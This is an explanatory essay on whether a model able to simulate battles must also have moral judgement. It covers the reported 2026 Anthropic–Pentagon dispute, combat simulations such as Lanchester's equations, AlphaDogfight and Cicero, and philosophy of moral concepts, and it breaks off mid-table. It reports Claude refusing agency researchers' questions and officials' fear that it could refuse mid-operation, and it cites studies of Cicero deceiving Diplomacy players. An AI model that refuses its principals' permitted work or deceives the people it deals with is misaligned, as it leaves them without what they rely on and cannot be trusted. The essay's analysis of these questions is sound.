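# Whether a model that can simulate battles must also have moral intuitions: do reasoning ability and ethical judgement share one source?

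## The claim and where it comes from

The inseparability claim is that a language model able to make complex decisions must also have moral judgement, and that nobody can remove this judgement without losing some of the ability. A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of writing to produce text, including plans, analyses and computer code. Moral judgement here means reaching one's own verdict about what is right or wrong, as opposed to reporting or predicting what others think. If the claim is true, a model good enough to plan an army's operations will also judge whether they are right. If it is false, the army can have a model that plans without judging, and the ethics a model shows depend on choices its makers could have made differently.

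The claim emerged in early 2026 from arguments about Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, and the terms on which the United States military could use it. No single author seems to have originated the claim.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 Claude was the only model approved for the Department of Defense's classified work, as Uren reported in *Is Claude Too Woke For War?* (2026). Anthropic prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that fire without a human in the loop. The department wanted the model available for "all lawful uses" (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*), and its officials argued that Congress, not a supplier, sets the limits on the military. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive,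 Dario Amodei, until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to grant unrestricted access. According to Wildeford's *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, Hegseth threatened to end a $200 million contract if Amodei refused, and either to designate the company a "supply chain risk" or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply.

Anthropic did not give way. President Trump ordered the federal government to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out (Fortune, 2026). Hegseth issued the formal designation on 3 March.

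Hours after Trump's order, the United States attacked Iran while still using Claude. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that US Central Command used the model for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". The inseparability claim focuses on the last of these uses, because simulating a battle sounds like it requires every kind of judgement.

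The phrase does not specify whether Claude worked out how a battle would go, summarised other software's results, or drafted scenarios for officers to discuss. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the military ran Claude together with Maven, a targeting system that Palantir has developed for years and that can recommend combat moves. Defense One (2026) judged that Claude was probably an add-on to Maven and not a necessary part of it. So the Iran reports establish that the military found Claude useful in planning, but not that Claude made the kind of many-sided decision the claim relies on.

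Anthropic's own case against the Pentagon did not rest on the inseparability claim either, since neither kind of reason it gave implies that Claude itself would object. The company objected on principle that surveillance of Americans would endanger civil liberties. It also argued that current models were not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, an engineering limit that might change with the next model. Nossel, in *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality*, finds it unclear which kind of reason was fundamental.

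Government officials worried about that. Gizmodo quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, complaining on television of a "policy preference that is baked into the model through its constitution". *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is a long document that describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants Claude to have, and the company uses it in training. One official asked whether Claude would follow an order that it judged immoral. The question presupposes that Claude judges orders and that its judgement could decide what it does.

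The same worry reached the courts. Anthropic challenged the designation in two separate proceedings and won in California in August. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled against it under a different statute, by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court relied on two pieces of evidence: researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it would not answer, and Anthropic had called a possible operation a breach of its terms of use. The department feared that people would die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the judges found this fear reasonable. (Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought in late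 November that it probably would.)

These two pieces of evidence carry very different weight for the inseparability claim. People at a company raised the terms-of-use objection from their reading of a contract, and a supplier of map software could have done the same. Only the unanswered questions concern the model's behaviour. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved these refusals to answer, which suggests that they were not very deeply rooted.

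### Two versions of the claim, and the opposing view

One version of the claim appeared in the last week of February, before Hegseth's deadline expired. Its author had worked with Claude almost daily for seven months and reported that, without being prompted to, the model's reasoning about military ethics consistently agreed with positions that generals and international bodies had taken on autonomous weapons. The author argued that meeting Hegseth's demand would override this reasoning and leave the military with a model that was worse at everything else too. The argument relied on Anthropic's own research, which the author read as showing that training a model towards good behaviour had also made it more capable.

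Even if one course of training improves two things at once, it does not follow that they are inseparable, because another course might improve only one of them. The author admitted not knowing whether the finding would hold outside Anthropic's particular method. Only experiments can show whether a model can lose its ethics without losing ability.

The New Yorker's account of the dispute raised the possibility that no model can be both perfectly competent and perfectly obedient. Seth Lazar, a philosopher who studies the moral abilities of language models, gives a good reason to take this seriously. He argues in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that as models act in more kinds of situations, nobody can write a rule for each one. Any set of instructions will be incomplete and ambiguous, so something has to interpret it. Anthropic gives a similar reason for its constitution. A spokesperson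 told Fortune (2026) in January that models need to apply broad principles in new situations "rather than mechanically follow specific rules". Lazar even suspects that Anthropic's programming agents did so well in late 2025 partly because the underlying models could work out for themselves how to act responsibly in many domains.

The argument from incomplete instructions establishes a need for interpretation. A good staff officer interprets incomplete orders by asking what the commander wants to achieve. That takes a great deal of judgement, but the officer applies the commander's standard. To conclude that a model might refuse on moral grounds, one must also assume that skill in interpreting what others want brings with it a view of one's own about whether they ought to want it. Perhaps it does, but that is the point in dispute, and the need for interpretation does not settle it.

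The opposing view is that Claude is ordinary software and how it behaves is an engineering matter. The Pentagon took this position when it argued that AI is no different from any other technology. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI business, has a related complaint about Anthropic's constitution. eWeek's *Microsoft CEO Claude Consciousness Speculation ‘Dangerous’* reports his fear that the constitution's language about the model's possible inner states will encourage people to see more in the model's responses than the output of software. Suleyman is objecting to talk of machine consciousness and does not discuss whether ability and ethics can be separated, but his view of responses can also be applied to refusals. If a refusal is an output like any other, it has causes in the training, and engineers who dislike it can change the training.

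The dispute itself provides some evidence for this view. Anthropic said in its complaint against the government that many of its usual restrictions do not apply when the military uses Claude, and that the model is then "less prone to refuse requests that would be prohibited in the civilian context" (quoted by Nossel). Uren adds that Anthropic itself says the constitution does not cover special-purpose models. The company had evidently changed which requests Claude refuses, and the Pentagon was still eager to have the model, with one official telling reporters that the department needed the models because "they are that good".

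This evidence is inconclusive, however, because a model that refuses less in military service might have lost some of its ethics or might be applying much the same ethics to a different role. Soldiers are allowed to do things that civilians are not, and most people do not conclude that soldiers lack moral judgement. Uren takes a position between the two camps. He observes that armed forces instil military values in their personnel, so a machine meant to replace human decisions would need to understand those values too. Suitable training, in his view, would have to replace the constitution and not merely delete it. If he is right, a capable military model needs some values, but not necessarily the ones Anthropic chose.

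Everyone in this argument accepts that Claude is software. They disagree about whether engineers can adjust the behaviour of this kind of software one trait at a time. Lazar gives an example where they apparently could not. Developers train models to obey the rules that apply to the models themselves, and he says this training also makes the models refuse to help users get round absurd or unjust rules, which nobody would have asked for. Traits in a language model can be linked in ways its makers did not intend. The inseparability claim is a very strong version of this idea, in which competence and conscience are so tightly linked that no training can separate them.

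### How a language model is made

How plausible this is depends partly on where a model's abilities come from, and developers build a model in two main stages.

In the first stage, pretraining, the developer feeds the model a vast collection of text, cut into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the actual next token a probability of *p*, its penalty is −log *p*, which is zero when the model was certain and right, and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this a huge number of times. The procedure has no separate objective for morality, chess or logistics. The model gets better at them to the extent that this helps it predict text about them.

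Lazar thinks models clearly gain some moral understanding from predicting text, as they gain much other knowledge. He finds it puzzling that they learn good moral reasoning when the same text contains so much bad reasoning. But a pretrained model has no settled outlook, and can continue a pacifist's sermon as easily as a warlord's speech. Lazar's hypothesis, which some of his group's research supports, is that such a model is a mixture of billions of possible characters.

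Post-training, the later stages of training, shapes how the model answers, what it refuses and what character it shows. Developers may give the model examples of good answers, or have people or other models grade its answers and then adjust its weights to make highly graded answers more likely. Anthropic's method uses written principles. According to an older description from Anthropic, the model first learns to criticise and revise its own responses using these principles, and AI feedback then provides much of the evaluation of its outputs. Under Lazar's hypothesis, post-training brings one character out of the mixture and strengthens it.

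Both sides can find support in this account. Moral and military understanding come from the same pretraining and are stored in the same weights, which fits the idea of a common source. But the tendency to answer as one steady character that refuses to do particular things depends heavily on post-training, where developers could choose differently.

### Two kinds of moral competence

So far, "ethics" has meant both moral understanding and moral conduct, but the argument depends on separating them. Lazar, citing a 2013 article on moral expertise by the philosopher Julia Driver, distinguishes two kinds of moral competence. Analytical moral competence is the ability to recognise and understand moral reasons and to see which act they support. Practical moral competence is the disposition to act as those reasons require.

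In people, skill at moral reasoning and good conduct can each occur without much of the other. Someone may know the right action and not want to take it, and someone who is hopeless at explaining moral reasons may still reliably do the decent thing. Lazar remarks that people who want to behave better do not usually regard a doctorate in moral philosophy as the most direct route. Anthropic likewise says in its constitution that it is less interested in Claude's ethical theorising than in Claude's knowing how to be ethical in a specific situation (reproduced in thezvi, *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*).

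Moral understanding and the practical competence to act on it are harder to tell apart in a language model than in a person, because most of what a model does is write. When Claude writes that a strike would be wrong, it may only be showing that it understands the ethics. Its practical competence can be tested by asking it to plan the strike, preferably with instructions that press it to go ahead.

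### The argument in steps

The inseparability claim can be stated as an argument using these terms. None of the writers above sets out the argument in full, so the following is a reconstruction.

1. Simulating battles well takes decisions that weigh many factors, including how people will act.
2. Weighing these factors requires moral judgement.
3. That judgement comes from the same general ability as the rest of the model's reasoning.
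4. So a model that is capable enough has moral intuitions.
5. Nobody can remove these intuitions without loss of ability.

In step 3, general ability means what a model's scores across unrelated tests of reasoning, knowledge and coding have in common. A moral intuition is an immediate sense, without deliberate inference, that an act is right or wrong.

Two inferences in this argument look weak, whether or not its premises are true. The first is from moral judgement in steps 2 and 3 to moral intuitions in step 4. A being could in principle reach every moral verdict by slow calculation and have no intuitions, so the argument needs a further premise about how a model reaches its verdicts. The second is from step 4 to step 5, which doesn't follow from step 4 alone because two abilities can have one source and still be separable afterwards. For example, a person who learned French and German with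 the same memory can lose their German through disuse and stay fluent in French. Someone who defends step 5 has to show that ethics and planning remain entangled once a model has learned them, and a shared origin is only weak evidence of that.

The conclusion also has three readings, and an example may help distinguish them. Suppose a planner asks a model to compare two ways of taking a town, and the faster one involves shelling a district where civilians are sheltering.

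On the weak reading, a capable model has moral knowledge. It recognises that civilians in the district are a reason against shelling, and it can explain that reason and describe how the townspeople, an allied government or a military lawyer would see the matter. On the middle reading, the model also judges for itself that the faster plan is wrong, rather than only predicting what others would think. On the strong reading, that judgement also motivates it to warn the planner, argue for the slower plan or refuse to help with the shelling.

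The weak reading is by far the easiest to defend, and it makes step 5 most plausible. A model that had lost all knowledge of what people find outrageous would predict their behaviour badly, and so would simulate wars badly. But the Pentagon has nothing to fear from the weak reading, because a model could know exactly why shelling the district is wrong, use that knowledge to predict the reaction, and still produce the firing plan. The official who asked about immoral orders and the judges who considered a refusal in the middle of an operation were both concerned with the strong reading.

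The evidence in the February version of the claim does not support that strong a conclusion. Coherent answers that agree with established military ethics are evidence of moral knowledge. Their author conceded that they could not be proven to come from genuine moral reasoning rather than sophisticated pattern matching, so even the middle reading remains unsettled. Answers given in conversation also reveal little about what a model would do when asked to write a firing plan.

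On the strong reading, a capable model *must* have moral judgement, so a single clear dissociation (a case where one ability or disposition is present without another) would refute the claim. One such case would be a model that simulates battles well and recognises the moral reasons against a plan, but carries it out anyway. Even then, capable models might tend to behave better than weak ones.

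## What a model needs in order to simulate a battle

Step 1 of the argument is that simulating battles well requires decisions that weigh many factors, including how people will act. Whether that is true depends on the kind of simulation. Simulations range from a pair of equations to an exercise about a crisis between nuclear powers, and they have to represent very different things.

### Counting forces

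The simplest simulations represent only numbers and firepower. During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester and a Russian, M. Osipov, independently worked out how two forces wear each other down with aimed fire. Let *A* and *B* be the number of units each side has left. Let α be the number of enemy units that one *A* unit puts out of action per unit of time, and β the same for one *B* unit. Then

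d*A*/d*t* = −β*B*

d*B*/d*t* = −α*A*

Each side loses units at a rate that depends on how many enemies are still shooting. Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and gives α*A* d*A* = β*B* d*B*. Integrating both sides gives

α*A*² − β*B*² = constant

The quantity on the left stays constant throughout the battle. If it is positive, side *A* wins. This is Lanchester's square law, under which a force's strength is proportional to the effectiveness of its units and to the square of their number. A force half the size of its enemy therefore needs units four times as effective to draw.

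Suppose 1,000 units meet 700 of equal effectiveness and both sides fight to the finish. The constant (leaving out α and β, which are equal) is 1,000² − 700² = 510,000. The larger force destroys all 700 opponents and has √510,000, or about 714, units left, so it loses about 286. Under the same law, the smaller force does better if it can fight the larger one in two separate halves of 500. It destroys the first half and has about 490 units left. The second half then defeats those 490 but has only 100 units left.

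None of this calculation concerns morality, and a pocket calculator can do it. The law is crude because it assumes that every unit can always fire at the enemy and that losses build up gradually. Even so, many of the US Army's combat simulations still relied on modified versions of it in 2017. Frightened or unwilling soldiers shoot less effectively, which changes α and β, but an analyst estimates that effect and enters it as a number. Step 1 is therefore false as a claim about battle simulation in general.

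### Flying a fighter

A defender of the inseparability claim can fairly reply that solving two equations is not a complex decision, so air combat is a better test. In 2019 and 2020 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which programs from eight teams fought simulated duels between F-16 fighters. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) reports that the winning program, from Heron Systems, then beat a human F-16 pilot by five fights to nil.

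The runner-up came from Lockheed Martin. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021), its developers describe the simulator that all the programs used. Fifty times per simulated second, a program could read the position, speed, orientation and remaining "health" of both aircraft, and it then set its throttle and control surfaces. It damaged the opponent by keeping it inside a narrow cone ahead of its own nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance of *d* feet, the damage per second was (3,000 − *d*)/2,500, which is 1 at 500 feet and 0.5 at 1,750 feet. The simulator's reward was the damage dealt. Lockheed's team used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and training makes those that lead to more reward more likely.

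This means accounting for many interacting factors, none of which concerns what anybody values. The programs did not necessarily need examples of human flying either. According to DeMay and colleagues, the organisers' own best program learned by fighting past versions of itself, without human input.

Heron's program won by flying straight at its opponent while firing, sometimes coming within 100 feet of a collision (Center for Public Integrity, *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*). Air Force training rules set a minimum distance of 500 feet. Banger had built his habits on those rules, and the program had an advantage because it didn't have to follow them (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*). The program therefore did better in the simulator because it lacked a restraint that protects human lives. In a real fight,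 that restraint also has a tactical purpose, since a pilot who destroys an aircraft at such close range may fly into the wreckage.

The programs in DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials had perfect information about their opponents, which no real pilot has. Even so, the trials show that a system can make fast, complex combat decisions without any representation of human values, although someone else has to decide whether to fight. The program manager, quoted in DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), wanted software to handle the dogfighting while the pilot concentrated on "higher-level strategy as a battle manager".

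### Bargaining with people

Values matter when a system has to deal with people whose cooperation it needs. In the board game Diplomacy, set in Europe on the eve of the First World War, seven players compete for territory. Each turn, they negotiate privately in pairs and then all move at once, and no one has to keep their promises. The players start out roughly equal, so it is hard to get ahead without an ally, but each is trying to win alone, and alliances tend to end in betrayal.

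In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 games of Diplomacy in an anonymous online league and scored more than double the average of the human players (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, 2022). Earlier work by the same research group shows why this was hard. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a program that trains only against itself can in principle become unbeatable. A program the researchers trained this way for Diplomacy without messages was superhuman in two-player versions of the game, but it did badly in games with several humans because its play did not fit the norms and expectations of its potential allies. A Diplomacy program therefore has to get human norms right as facts about the world, much as a flight program has to get air resistance right.

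Cicero learned these facts from records of more than 125,000 human games, about 40,000 of them with conversations. One part of the program uses the board and the conversation so far to predict what each player is likely to do, then chooses Cicero's moves based on those predictions. Its training included a penalty for straying too far from how humans play. A language model turns the plan into messages, and filters remove those that are nonsensical or strategically poor. In this design, knowledge about trust and resentment consists of probabilities about what people will do next.

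Cicero's designers also treated honesty as a technical matter. Lies make messages a less reliable guide to the moves that follow, so the designers trained the part that infers players' plans only on situations in which a player had probably been truthful. During play, Cicero based its messages on the moves it planned at that moment, which made it easier to coordinate with. But it recalculated the plan after every message, so a promise that matched the plan when sent could be out of date a few messages later.

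Researchers disagree about how deceptive Cicero was. *AI Deception* (2023) describes a commitment it never intended to keep, an attack on a player with whom it had a non-aggression agreement, and a false story about having a girlfriend. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen games between Cicero and humans and found that it won nearly all of them while being less deceptive and less persuasive than the human players. Both accounts can be true, since a program can tell some lies and still tell fewer than people playing a game that involves betrayal. Neither gives the inseparability claim much support, because if Cicero was deceitful, its skill did not make it honest, and if it was fairly honest, its design is enough to explain that.

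Wongkamjan and colleagues count a commitment as broken, and score it 1, if the promised action is not among the orders the player finally submits; otherwise they score it 0. A program can compute this score, and predict how the other player will respond, without any view on whether breaking the promise was wrong.

It is unclear how much Cicero's success depended on understanding people. In 180 games among copies of Cicero, the most useful form of communication added only about 0.2 supply centres (the territories that decide the game) to a player's result, with a margin of error that included zero. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. However, copies of one program already share the same expectations, so communication is less useful to them than to strangers. The failure of the earlier self-trained program is better evidence that human norms matter, but Cicero seems to have won mainly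 through tactics in games with people too.

### The will to fight

In Lanchester's equations the losing side fights until nobody is left, but real garrisons surrender. Suppose the 700 units in the earlier example surrender once 30 per cent of them have fallen, which leaves 490. The larger force then has √(510,000 + 490²), or about 866 units. The defenders' surrender more than halves the attacker's losses, from 286 units to 134.

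An analyst can enter the 30 per cent figure as an assumption, and the simulation is then no more about people than before. But the real figure might depend on how the attacker treats prisoners, whether the soldiers think their government deserves their loyalty, or whether the shelling has killed their families. A planner can't use the equations to predict how the defenders' resolve would change after the attacker shelled a district full of civilians. The same limit applies to whole wars. France withdrew from Indochina in 1954 although its forces had inflicted much heavier losses than they suffered.

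John James, an investor, and Alia Brahimi, a researcher, argue in a piece for the Atlantic Council that commanders see risk and opportunity through their history, ideology and sense of honour and legitimacy. Surveillance feeds do not contain these things, so a system that works only from such data will wrongly predict what an opponent will do. For example, a Chinese commander influenced by the 1979 war with Vietnam might be cautious in mountains. A language model could learn the reasons from memoirs, but most automated models would miss them. A model that counted a jihadist group's fighters and attacks would likewise miss the religious meaning that particular places and deaths have for its members.

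Honour, fear and legitimacy almost certainly affect how people fight. Whether language models can predict these effects well enough to be useful is much less certain. James and Brahimi report no comparison between simulators with and without such knowledge, and James's firm invests in military AI. They point out that chatbots can pass false-belief tests, which require realising that a person will look for an object where she wrongly thinks it is, but predicting when a government will lose its people's support is much harder.

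If they are right, a good simulator of crises needs detailed information about what its subjects value, but only as facts about particular people. To anticipate an attack by a group that glorifies martyrdom, a model must represent martyrdom as attractive to the attackers, but nobody would want the model itself to be attracted to it. Predicting outrage is likewise a different task from judging whether it is justified.

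### Scoring ethics separately

Ethics can also enter a military model directly, as a quantity of its own. Reed, Petty and colleagues (2016), in *A principles-based model of ethical considerations in military decision making*, built a model that compares two courses of action by how badly each violates four principles. The principles are avoiding harm to civilians, military necessity, proportionality and a reasonable prospect of success. The model in effect gives each course of action a score

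*V* = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + *w*₃*v*₃ + *w*₄*v*₄

where each *v* is the extent to which the action violates a principle and each *w* is that principle's weight. The action with the lower score is ethically preferable. Military effectiveness and logistics do not appear in the formula. The commander considers them separately.

To find the weights, the researchers asked 141 people, 86 of them experts in military affairs or the humanities, to judge six invented scenarios. Each required choosing which of two principles to violate. In one, enemy troops have occupied a village. A ground assault would kill or injure about 700 civilians. An air strike on the enemy's base would harm no civilians, but it would cause 5,000 casualties among combatants, mostly the enemy's, and escalate the conflict. The weights that best matched the experts' judgements were 1.00 for civilians, 0.65 for necessity, 0.25 for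 proportionality and 0 for prospect of success. If each violation counts as 1, the assault scores 1.00 and the air strike 0.25, so the model ranks the air strike as better.

The published agreement scores imply that two experts gave matching answers about 37 per cent of the time, barely more than the 36 per cent for an expert and a random guess. The fitted model matched the experts about 47 per cent of the time. But Reed and colleagues tested it on the same six scenarios they had used to choose its weights, so its performance on new dilemmas is unknown. They also do not claim that it reproduces how the experts think.

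This is a thin model of moral judgement, but its design clearly separates ethics from effectiveness. A commander could set all four weights to zero without changing any estimate of casualties or chances of victory. The researchers worry that someone might adjust the weights to justify a questionable plan.

The separation is easy here partly because the designers told the model which action violated which principle, whereas a language model would have to recognise the violation in a description of the plan. The 700 civilian casualties count against the assault morally, but they also help predict whether the surviving villagers will support the army that retook their village. Removing their moral weight would not remove them from that prediction, and a planner who wanted accurate forecasts would have good reason to keep them there.

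### What is left of step 1

Step 1 holds in a narrower form: a general model that simulates how people act in war must represent what those people value, including what they find outrageous. This claim doesn't cover attrition equations or simulated dogfights, which don't model how people act in this sense. It also doesn't cover specialised programs, which can use a surrender threshold or a list of violated principles that somebody else has supplied. A general model has to work out such things for itself in situations its designers did not foresee, and for that it needs knowledge of human values.

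Claude's reported work on the war with Iran may or may not have required knowledge of what people value. Summarising the results of targeting software takes little such knowledge, but drafting scenarios about how Iranian commanders and civilians would respond to a strike takes a great deal.

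## Predicting moral reactions and judging for oneself

Step 2 of the argument is that weighing what people value, along with the other factors in a battle, requires moral judgement, meaning a verdict of one's own. Whether that is true depends on how much of this weighing a planner can do using only other people's verdicts.

### Moral words in inverted commas

In *The Language of Morals* (1952), the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare distinguished two kinds of meaning that moral words usually have. Their descriptive meaning is the set of factual conditions for using them correctly, and their prescriptive meaning ties them to imperatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains that a statement is prescriptive if it entails at least one imperative, with the help of factual statements if necessary. Someone who sincerely says that the army ought not to shell a district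 is thereby committed to the imperative "Do not shell it."

People can also use a moral word without its prescriptive meaning. Hare called this the inverted-commas use, because the speaker could put the word in quotation marks. A foreign diplomat who warns a colleague that it would be "wrong" to serve wine at a dinner in Tehran means that the guests will think it wrong, and may not think so personally. Hare pointed out that "I ought to do this" can mix three claims: that generally accepted standards require the act, that the speaker has a feeling of obligation, and that the speaker really ought to do it. The first two are factual claims, one about society and one about the speaker's psychology, and only the third is a moral judgement.

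Orders work the same way when somebody quotes them. *Logic Fact and representation*, a study of Hare's philosophy, gives the example of someone remarking that Guillem said "obre la finestra" (Catalan for "open the window"). The speaker reports an order without telling anyone to open anything.

Simulations of adversaries seem to need only the inverted-commas use of moral words. Suppose a planner asks how the people of an occupied town would react if soldiers searched the mosque with dogs. A useful answer might be that most of them will consider it a desecration, the imam will denounce it on Friday, and informants will stop talking to the soldiers. The answer can be correct whether or not its source thinks the search is wrong. It would be just as useful to an occupier looking for the most effective way to humiliate the town.

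A human analyst would often predict how people will react to something they consider sacrilege by imagining their own reaction, so an analyst with no moral feelings might do it badly. A language model can instead draw on the huge number of accounts of such reactions in its training data.

### Whose verdict is it?

It is also hard to treat a language model's moral statements as its own, because of how it produces characters. *Simulators* (2022), an essay published under the name Janus, argues that a model trained to predict text is a simulator, which can run many different characters much as the laws of physics govern many different objects. The simulator need not share any of the characters' opinions or goals.

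Murray Shanahan and two colleagues developed a related view in *Role play with large language models* (2023). On their view, the model maintains a range of characters consistent with the conversation so far, and each new reply narrows the range. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which an honest human player thinks of an object before answering, but a chatbot may never have settled on one. If the user regenerates the chatbot's final answer, it may name a different object that fits all its earlier replies equally well.

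Moral verdicts might work like this too. A good model can write a staff meeting in which a humane officer and a cruel one discuss shelling a district where civilians are sheltering. The humane officer says that the shelling would be a crime, and the cruel one says that the townspeople were warned and should have left. Neither speech shows what the model itself thinks, because if the first showed that it condemns the shelling, the second would show equally well that it approves. The model may have no view of its own, only the ability to write both speeches.

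One reply to the role-play view is that models such as Claude also have a default character from post-training. If that character gives the same answer about the shelling in thousands of conversations, under pressure and in different wordings, it seems reasonable to call the answer its verdict. Even if the character is just one more role, an actor who played the same part all day for life would be hard to distinguish from a person with that personality. For an army, the character's stability matters more than whether it is called a role.

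This reply allows for a model with moral judgement, but it doesn't show that planning requires such judgement. Different post-training might have produced a character much more like the cruel officer, and experiments would be needed to find out whether that character would plan equally well.

The staff meeting also provides some evidence for the other side. To write a convincing humane officer in a situation that nobody has described before, a model has to work out what a humane person would notice and object to, because stock phrases about the value of life would not be convincing. This requires reasoning about moral considerations, even though the officer is invented, and some philosophers have argued that nobody can do it without at least partly sharing the humane person's moral outlook.

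### Words like "cruel"

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams called ideas such as cruelty, courage and treachery "thick concepts". Calling an act cruel describes it as well as condemning it, while calling it wrong gives very little description.

John McDowell had already used concepts of this kind in a 1981 essay against Hare and other philosophers who divide moral words into a factual description and an attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* sets out his argument in two premises and a conclusion. Applied to cruelty, it runs roughly as follows:

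- If "cruel" divides into a factual description that fits all and only cruel acts, plus a negative attitude, then an outsider could learn the description alone. The outsider could then tell which new acts people would call cruel without understanding what anyone has against cruelty.
- No outsider could do this.
- Therefore "cruel" does not divide in this way.

The difficulty of writing the description supports the second premise. Beating a dog is cruel, and so is ignoring a child for a week, or praising a bad singer so that she will perform for people who will laugh at her. It is hard to say what these acts have in common without relying on an understanding of cruelty. Some philosophers conclude that only evaluative similarities unite cruel acts, a thesis known as shapelessness. If they are right, someone who relied on factual resemblances alone would eventually misjudge some new cases.

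A defender of step 2 can build on this. People at war call things cruel, cowardly and excessive, and act on those opinions. A simulator has to predict how they will apply these words to new events, so it has to grasp the evaluative point of the words. The defender may say that this is already a kind of moral judgement.

The last step is the weak one, and McDowell did not take it. In passages quoted in Blomberg's *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument* (2007), McDowell's outsider does not even try to make sense of what a community admires. McDowell says "there need be no difficulty" in predicting a community's usage without sharing its admiration. Williams took a similar position. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, he thought that an anthropologist must "grasp imaginatively" the point of a word like "chaste", as if she accepted it, to anticipate how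 people will use it, but that she need not live by it herself.

An atheist from a devout family can usually tell what her parents will call blasphemous without sharing their beliefs. In war, a simulator often has to predict the moral reactions of both sides at once. If a mayor negotiates with the occupying army to keep the hospital open, the resistance may see him as a collaborator, while the occupiers may see him as a sensible man. A model that predicts both reactions must be able to apply "collaborator" as the resistance would and withhold it as the occupiers would. It cannot share both outlooks, so its skill cannot depend on sharing the outlook it predicts.

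Hare thought an outsider needed even less than Williams's anthropologist. In a 1997 passage that Blomberg quotes, he imagines being a "hard-bitten person" who recognises the qualities people call kind but doesn't value them. Hare thinks he could easily predict that people who value kindness will also call someone kind whose qualities are slightly different but very similar. Blomberg objects that Hare has assumed what he needed to prove, because he starts with a factual sense of "kind", and McDowell's point was that there may be no such sense. The underlying disagreement is over whether the similarity between the old cases and the new one is factual or evaluative.

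Language models make this dispute less important for step 2 than it looks. Suppose a model accurately predicts which new acts people will call cruel. It may have found a factual pattern that cruel acts share but that is too complicated for anyone to write down, in which case Hare is right. Or there may be no such pattern, and the model has learned the evaluative point of the word from the way people write, in which case McDowell is right. Either way, it doesn't follow that the model is against cruelty.

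Other philosophers agree that McDowell's outsider would fail but still hold that description and evaluation are separate parts of a thick concept. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka proposed in 2009 that a courageous act is, roughly, one that is good because the person doing it accepts harm, or the risk of it, for the sake of goods greater than that harm. Nobody can apply this definition without a view about which goals are good and how good they are, so an outsider who knew only the factual part could not tell courage from foolhardiness. But to predict what a particular community will call courageous, the outsider only needs to know which goals that community considers worth the risk.

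Simon Blackburn gives a moral reason for keeping description and evaluation separate. Some men call adult women "cute", admiring them for seeming childlike and unthreatening. Blackburn thinks we can criticise this only if we can distinguish the appearance from the admiration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his opponents may be able to make the same criticism in their own terms, so his argument is not decisive. But people obviously can understand an evaluation and reject it, and both camps must explain how.

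Blomberg concludes that McDowell's argument is remarkably weak for one that philosophers invoke so often, since it depends on a disputed intuition about an imaginary observer. That may be too harsh, because the argument makes it likely that a good simulator of people needs something like the anthropologist's understanding, and not just a table of which groups object to what. Such a simulator would have substantial analytical moral competence, but it could still use that understanding to choose the cruellest plan.

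### Two strikes on a depot

A planner has to predict reactions and also recommend one course of action over another, and a report of what various people would think is not a recommendation. Step 2 might therefore be true of choosing a course of action even if it is false of predicting reactions.

The laws of war have a rule for choices of this kind, called proportionality. Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, prohibits attacks that may be expected to cause civilian losses "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The United States never ratified the protocol, but its armed forces accept a rule of proportionality.

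Suppose that an army wants to destroy an ammunition depot and has two options. Strike A is certain to destroy it, and the planner expects it to kill 12 civilians. Strike B has a 70 per cent chance of destroying it and an expected toll of 2. Let *V* be the value of destroying the depot, measured in civilian lives. If nothing else counts, the two strikes score

A: *V* − 12

B: 0.7*V* − 2

Strike A ranks higher only if *V* − 12 > 0.7*V* − 2, which simplifies to 0.3*V* > 10. The depot would have to be worth more than about 33 lives. Not attacking scores 0, so strike B is better than doing nothing once *V* exceeds 2/0.7, or about 2.9. Three different valuations of the depot therefore produce three different recommendations:

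| Value of the depot (*V*) | Strike A | Strike B | No strike | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 lives | −10 | −0.6 | 0 | No strike |
| 20 lives | 8 | 12 | 0 | Strike B |
| 50 lives | 38 | 33 | 0 | Strike A |

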